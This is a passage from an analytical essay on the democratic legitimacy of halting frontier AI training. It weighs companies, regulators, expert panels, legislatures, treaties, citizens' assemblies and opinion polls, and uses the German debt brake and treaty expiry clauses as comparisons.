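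Moving the decision into government does not by itself make it democratic, and Austin's complaint applies to officials as well as executives. In September, President Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down, then invited their leaders to sign a voluntary accord. Congress did not vote on the threat or the accord. A regulator like the one Ramos wants would have the same problem unless a legislature had told it how much risk to allow.

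Independent experts would know more than legislators and have less to gain than companies. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than either the federal government or industry to handle AI guardrails. The United Nations already has a Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 researchers. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) describes the panel's task as building the evidence, which diplomats would then turn into policy.

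That is a sensible division of labour, because an AI researcher has no special knowledge of how much a delayed medicine matters. The public seems to want both kinds of argument. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), Americans wanted policy debates to focus 57 percent on science and 42 percent on the public's values.

Experts also need someone to act on their findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

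### Legislatures and treaty negotiators

Voters can remove legislators who set a bad threshold, but not a company or a panel of scientists that does so. A legislature's main weakness is that it may fail to set a threshold at all.

Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have 56 of the 100 senators and at least 250 members of the House in the new US Congress. An AI bill would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which Wiblin thinks is probably possible. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted for a halt, an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

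The obstacles to passing a halt would also protect it once it was law. Forty-one senators could block a bill that imposed a halt, and forty-one could later block its repeal, even if most voters wanted the change. This would help opponents of a halt before it was enacted and supporters afterward.

An American law could not stop a Chinese company from training a model in China. Only an agreement between the two governments could bind both countries, which is the best argument for letting treaty negotiators set the threshold. But negotiators bargain, and they might settle on a limit because it preserves one side's lead or because neither side's favourite company has reached it. Legislators asked to ratify the treaty would then have to accept or reject it as a whole, as Danish, French and Irish voters did with the Maastricht Treaty.

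### A global citizens' assembly

In September 2026, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argued that neither companies nor governments could credibly set the pace of AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they compare the AI race to a stag hunt, where everyone does best by cooperating but nobody wants to cooperate alone.

Suppose two rival developers each choose whether to slow down. If both slow down, each gains 4. If both race, each gains 2. If only one races, it gains 3 and the other gets nothing. (The numbers are invented.) A developer that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *q* can expect 4*q* from slowing down and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from racing, so it should slow down when

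*4q > 2 + q*, which means *q > 2/3*

A developer will race if it is only 50 percent sure that its rival will slow down, even though both would prefer a shared slowdown. If it were 80 percent sure, it would slow down voluntarily.

Landemore and Tang say that this kind of assurance requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, which would help with verification. But the companies would hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds the evaluators apply to the models. A rival company would learn little from hearing that OpenAI had stayed within limits OpenAI chose, and a rival government would learn even less. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

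Landemore and Tang's argument depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, a developer would do better by racing no matter what its rival did, and no witness could change that. They think a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because it might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that considers the danger exaggerated may disagree, and Trump has dismissed the warnings in those terms, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026).

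It is also unclear whether the two governments would trust the assembly. A random sample of 1,000 people worldwide would include about 170 from China and 40 from the United States. Washington might doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely, and Beijing might distrust whoever chose the experts briefing the assembly. The assembly would still rely on inspectors to find out whether a company had crossed the limit.

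An assembly could also take too long. In August, Landemore suggested in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* starting with a quicker global consultation through chatbots, since ChatGPT alone has more than a billion monthly users. Within months, it could produce a draft statement of what people want AI to do and never do. Participants would then revise the draft in online discussions, and local and national assemblies would eventually feed into a global one.

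Landemore concedes that a statement based on chatbot users would have limited legitimacy, but points out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. She also cites an Economist investigation that found AI models tend to compress the world's moral diversity. The finished document would have no more legal force than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It might shape opinion over decades, but a halt needs an enforceable number, so governments would still have to turn the principles into law.

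Earlier forums give little guidance on choosing that number because they did not ask what chance of catastrophe would justify stopping an AI model. In 2023, about 1,000 Americans helped Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project write principles for a model. The core question, according to the project's page *Alignment Assemblies*, was which behavioural principles the public wants AI to follow. In 2022, Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality, and it later held forums on chatbots.

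*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies could set bounds in advance for officials who later have to act quickly. Members would not need to understand FLOP to discuss how many needless halts they would accept to prevent one catastrophe. Experts could then convert their answer into the probability of danger at which officials should halt a run. As in Wagner's formaldehyde example, the experts' method of estimating the danger could still matter more than the assembly's answer.

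Most people would never sit in the assembly, and they might not accept its answer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the focus on such temporary groups and recommends more attention to the lasting publics that shape collective behaviour. Holding an assembly too early could also do harm. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* imagines people still citing the conclusions of an early 1970s climate assembly, which had treated global warming as a distant problem, after the evidence had changed.

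### What support for a pause leaves open

If there is no time to convene an assembly, a legislature might turn to opinion polls. According to Austin, a Wall Street Journal poll found that 63 percent of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. That result gives a legislature almost no guidance on where to set the threshold, even though it sounds like a mandate for a halt.

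Imagine 100 voters, of whom 63 want a pause. Two very different electorates could produce that result:

| Preferred limit on training | Voters in electorate A | Voters in electorate B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 55 | 15 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 5 | 20 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 3 | 28 |
| No limit | 37 | 37 |

In electorate A, most voters want a limit of 10^24. In electorate B, a limit of 10^27, a thousand times looser, would beat any alternative in a two-way vote if voters always prefer the option closer to their preferred limit. A poll about "a pause" could not show this difference.

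The Wall Street Journal's question also combined two issues, where data centres are built and how capable AI should become. In the summer of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026) reported that 61 percent of 1,320 American adults surveyed opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49 percent in the spring, while views of AI in general had barely changed. Someone worried about a data centre next door might support the pause without having any view on AI capabilities.

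People's answers also depend on the alternatives they are offered. In June, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of options (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). They preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66 percent to 21, but preferred a ban to no regulation by 63 to 17. Supporters and opponents of a ban could each truthfully claim majority support by citing only one of these comparisons.

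Other polls show that Americans want slower AI development without settling what they would give up for it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September survey of 2,051 adults in which very few wanted to stop AI completely and most favoured slowing down, yet most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports an earlier poll, conducted by Change Research in April, in which a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even if it meant losing the lead to China. The second result is better evidence about support for a halt because respondents had to choose between the two aims.

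Polls show a similar tension over who should act. In July, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reported that 80 percent of 1,690 adults supported federal authority to block a risky system. But in January, 63 percent of the 1,005 registered voters in Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) had little faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. People who want the government to have this power but distrust how it would use it might favor a fixed rule, but neither survey asked about one.

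Polls about danger do not measure risk tolerance either. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which a third of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI. One respondent might call 1 percent a high risk and another might mean 30 percent. Even if both gave the same figure, only one of them might accept that risk for the sake of medical research, the only one of the 13 areas Annenberg asked about in which Americans expected AI to do more good than harm.

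### Whose consent counts

All these polls surveyed Americans. The United States and China, which would hold vetoes under the draft treaty, have about a fifth of the world's people. Their governments could decide how long the other four-fifths wait for new medicines and how much danger they live with. In a complaint published by Eunews, the campaign group Eumans similarly objects to AI developing on terms set "almost entirely by a handful of companies and two governments".

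Computing power helps explain which countries get a seat in negotiations. According to The Korea Times, the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent, which leaves about 5 percent for everyone else. A treaty without Kenya could therefore still stop nearly all frontier training. This concentration is a good reason to start negotiations with the United States and China, but it has no bearing on whether Kenyans deserve a say.

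International law does not allow two states to bind a third without its consent, but they could refuse to sell it chips until it signed. A Kenyan patient would wait longer for a medicine whether or not Kenya signed. She belongs to the public if everyone affected by a decision should have a voice, but not if only people who must obey the rule count. A Kenyan developer might still belong under that narrower test.

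The broader answer is hard to put into practice. A decision to let American companies keep training also affects people in Kenya, who would be harmed by any catastrophe but have no vote in Congress. So their exclusion is an objection to the present arrangement as well as to a halt.

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The draft treaty's suggested conditions for ending its halt include scientific consensus but not public consent.

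Under the Statement, scientists could not lift the ban just by declaring the technology safe. People who accepted that it was safe could still refuse it because they valued their work or did not want to depend on machines more capable than themselves. The Statement therefore treats the decision as partly a value choice, which critics of technical rules should welcome.

But the Statement is an open letter, not a draft law, and it does not define strong buy-in or specify which public has to give it. Suppose 70 percent of people in China and 40 percent in the United States wanted to lift the ban. Combined support would be about 64 percent, yet most Americans would be opposed. A treaty that adopted this condition would have to specify whether that was enough, and whether to measure support by referendum, assembly or poll. The AI Policy Institute's results show how much the choice of question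 could matter.

### How Germany loosened its debt brake

A rule that looks almost impossible to change may still be changed, though not necessarily when voters ask. In 2009, two-thirds of both chambers of the German parliament voted to write a debt brake into the constitution. It limited the federal government's structural deficit (the deficit adjusted for the state of the economy) to 0.35 percent of GDP.

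In February 2025, Germans elected a new Bundestag in which the far-right Alternative for Germany and the Left together held more than a third of the seats, enough to block a constitutional amendment. The old Bundestag could still meet until the new one convened on 25 March, and on 18 March it voted 512 to 206 to exempt defence spending above 1 percent of GDP from the debt brake and to create a separate €500 billion fund, mainly for infrastructure. Opponents had asked the Federal Constitutional Court to stop the vote, but it had refused. The chamber that represents the states agreed three days after the vote. Friedrich Merz, who was about to become chancellor, had campaigned on keeping the brake.

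Defenders of the change can point out that the old members kept their mandate until the new parliament met, and that the parties behind the amendment had just won more than half of the vote. Critics can reply that those parties used the old parliament because they expected to lose in the new one. Both are right, since elected representatives followed the correct procedure to reopen the rule but relied on votes from members whom the electorate had already replaced.

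Germany's constitution still limits federal structural borrowing to 0.35 percent of GDP, or roughly €15 billion a year on a GDP of about €4.3 trillion. But if the government spends €100 billion on defence, only the first €43 billion now counts toward the limit, and it can borrow the other €57 billion on top of the €15 billion. Legislators could loosen an AI halt in the same way, by exempting military models while keeping the limit at 10^24 operations, and anyone who watched only the number would miss the change.

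A two-thirds requirement protects a rule from narrow majorities but does not guarantee that the public takes part in changing it. Switzerland does guarantee this for its constitution, because voters must approve any amendment in a referendum. To protect an AI halt from an outgoing parliament, lawmakers could also require a second parliamentary vote after the next election, as Sweden does for constitutional amendments.

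### A treaty that expires

International agreements often specify even less about how they should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews eight cases, including the main nuclear treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. None includes criteria for determining that the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end as a whole.

The treaties mostly deal with states that want to leave early, and several allow this when "extraordinary events" threaten a state's supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although many other members do not recognise its withdrawal. These clauses let governments leave, but they do not help citizens who want their country to stay in the treaty and the limit to change.

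Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a halt by four standards: whether the condition reflects a real fall in the danger, whether everyone can tell when it has been met, whether it leaves states enough control over their own affairs, and whether it has worked in earlier treaties. No condition does well on all four. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research would be a much better measure of the danger, but states would argue over whether there had been enough.

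People would try to influence whether the treaty's condition for ending the halt was met. Developers would work towards meeting it, whether or not that made AI safer. Someone who wanted to prolong the halt could stage AI accidents if the treaty required a period without them. Leaving the decision to an expert council would not solve this, because the council might be more or less cautious than the governments or give less weight to unemployment.

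Finke therefore recommends putting the limit in place first and writing the conditions for relaxing it later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. These conditions would need the member states' approval. If the states could not agree in time, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest recent construction of a frontier data centre, so that members would have time to respond if an outsider began building one.

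The expiry date changes what a veto does:

| Rule | What it takes to loosen or end the limit | What happens if people cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Approval by a Council whose members each have a veto | The limit stays |
| Finke's proposed treaty | Agreed relaxation conditions, or the end of the term | The limit lapses |
| German debt brake | Two-thirds of both chambers | The limit stays |
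| Ordinary American statute | A new law, which usually needs 60 senators | The limit stays |

MIRI's treaty lets a government that fears AI keep the halt going by refusing to agree to anything else, while Finke's lets a government that wants to resume training end the halt by refusing to extend it. People who argue for an expiry date because it keeps a rule open to challenge are also giving the advantage in a deadlock to governments that want to resume training.

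If the compute threshold stayed fixed for a five-year term, the halt would loosen considerably without a vote. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a run of 10^24 operations at the end of the term could do what would take 243 times as many operations today. Members would need a quick way to lower the limit during the term, while the question of whether to end the halt would wait for the review.

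Finke's plan also leaves out the public. Governments would appoint the organisation and approve its conditions, and the sovereignty that Finke wants to protect belongs to states. A country could require a parliamentary vote before its government accepted the conditions, but the plan gives people in other countries no similar say.

### How often to reopen the question

Waldron's objection to binding later majorities favours frequent votes, while Kydland and Prescott's argument favours rare ones. The trade-off is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a halt is justified, but at each review there is a 10 percent chance that a temporary majority lifts it anyway, perhaps after heavy lobbying. With a review every year for ten years, the chance that the halt ends too early is

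*1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent*

With a review every five years, there are only two such votes, and the chance falls to 19 percent. But suppose instead that researchers find that the halt is unnecessary. If the discovery could come at any time, people would wait an average of six months for the next review under an annual schedule and two and a half years under a five-year one. Patients would suffer much of the harm from that wait.

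Long intervals also give developers time to plan. Finke notes that companies confident a treaty will lapse could spend its last years preparing to expand rapidly. A company might build a huge data centre in the fourth year, and its government would then face the temptation that Kydland and Prescott describe. A treaty could discourage this by restricting construction as well as training, though that would make the halt a greater burden for everyone.

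Reviews can be triggered by stated conditions as well as by dates. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes six levels of public power over AI decisions. At the first, a company or government decides alone. At the second, the public gives advice; at the third, it drafts rules that the authority can veto; and at the fourth, it makes binding decisions. At the fifth, the authority commits in advance to start a binding public process whenever a stated condition arises. At the sixth, the public also controls when and how these processes happen.

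Under an advance commitment of that kind, when a model crossed the formula's threshold, training would stop and an assembly would automatically begin to debate whether to resume it. New evidence that the threshold was too strict could also start that debate. Somebody would have to decide what evidence was enough, and a developer with good lawyers would be better at producing it than a group of patients.

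Regular turnover would make it harder for one assembly to settle the matter permanently. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would serve two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose among documents that set out how AI models should behave, and companies would have to adopt one to win federal contracts. Each new council could keep, amend or replace its predecessor's choices. A council on training halts could work the same way, although a two-year term would bring back some of the uncertainty that a firm rule is meant to remove.

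Ovadya and colleagues warn against giving binding power to a process that is not ready for it, for example because the participants are poorly informed or outsiders can manipulate them. A company that stood to gain billions from restarting a training run would have a strong incentive to manipulate the participants, and 100 people would be much easier to influence than an electorate.
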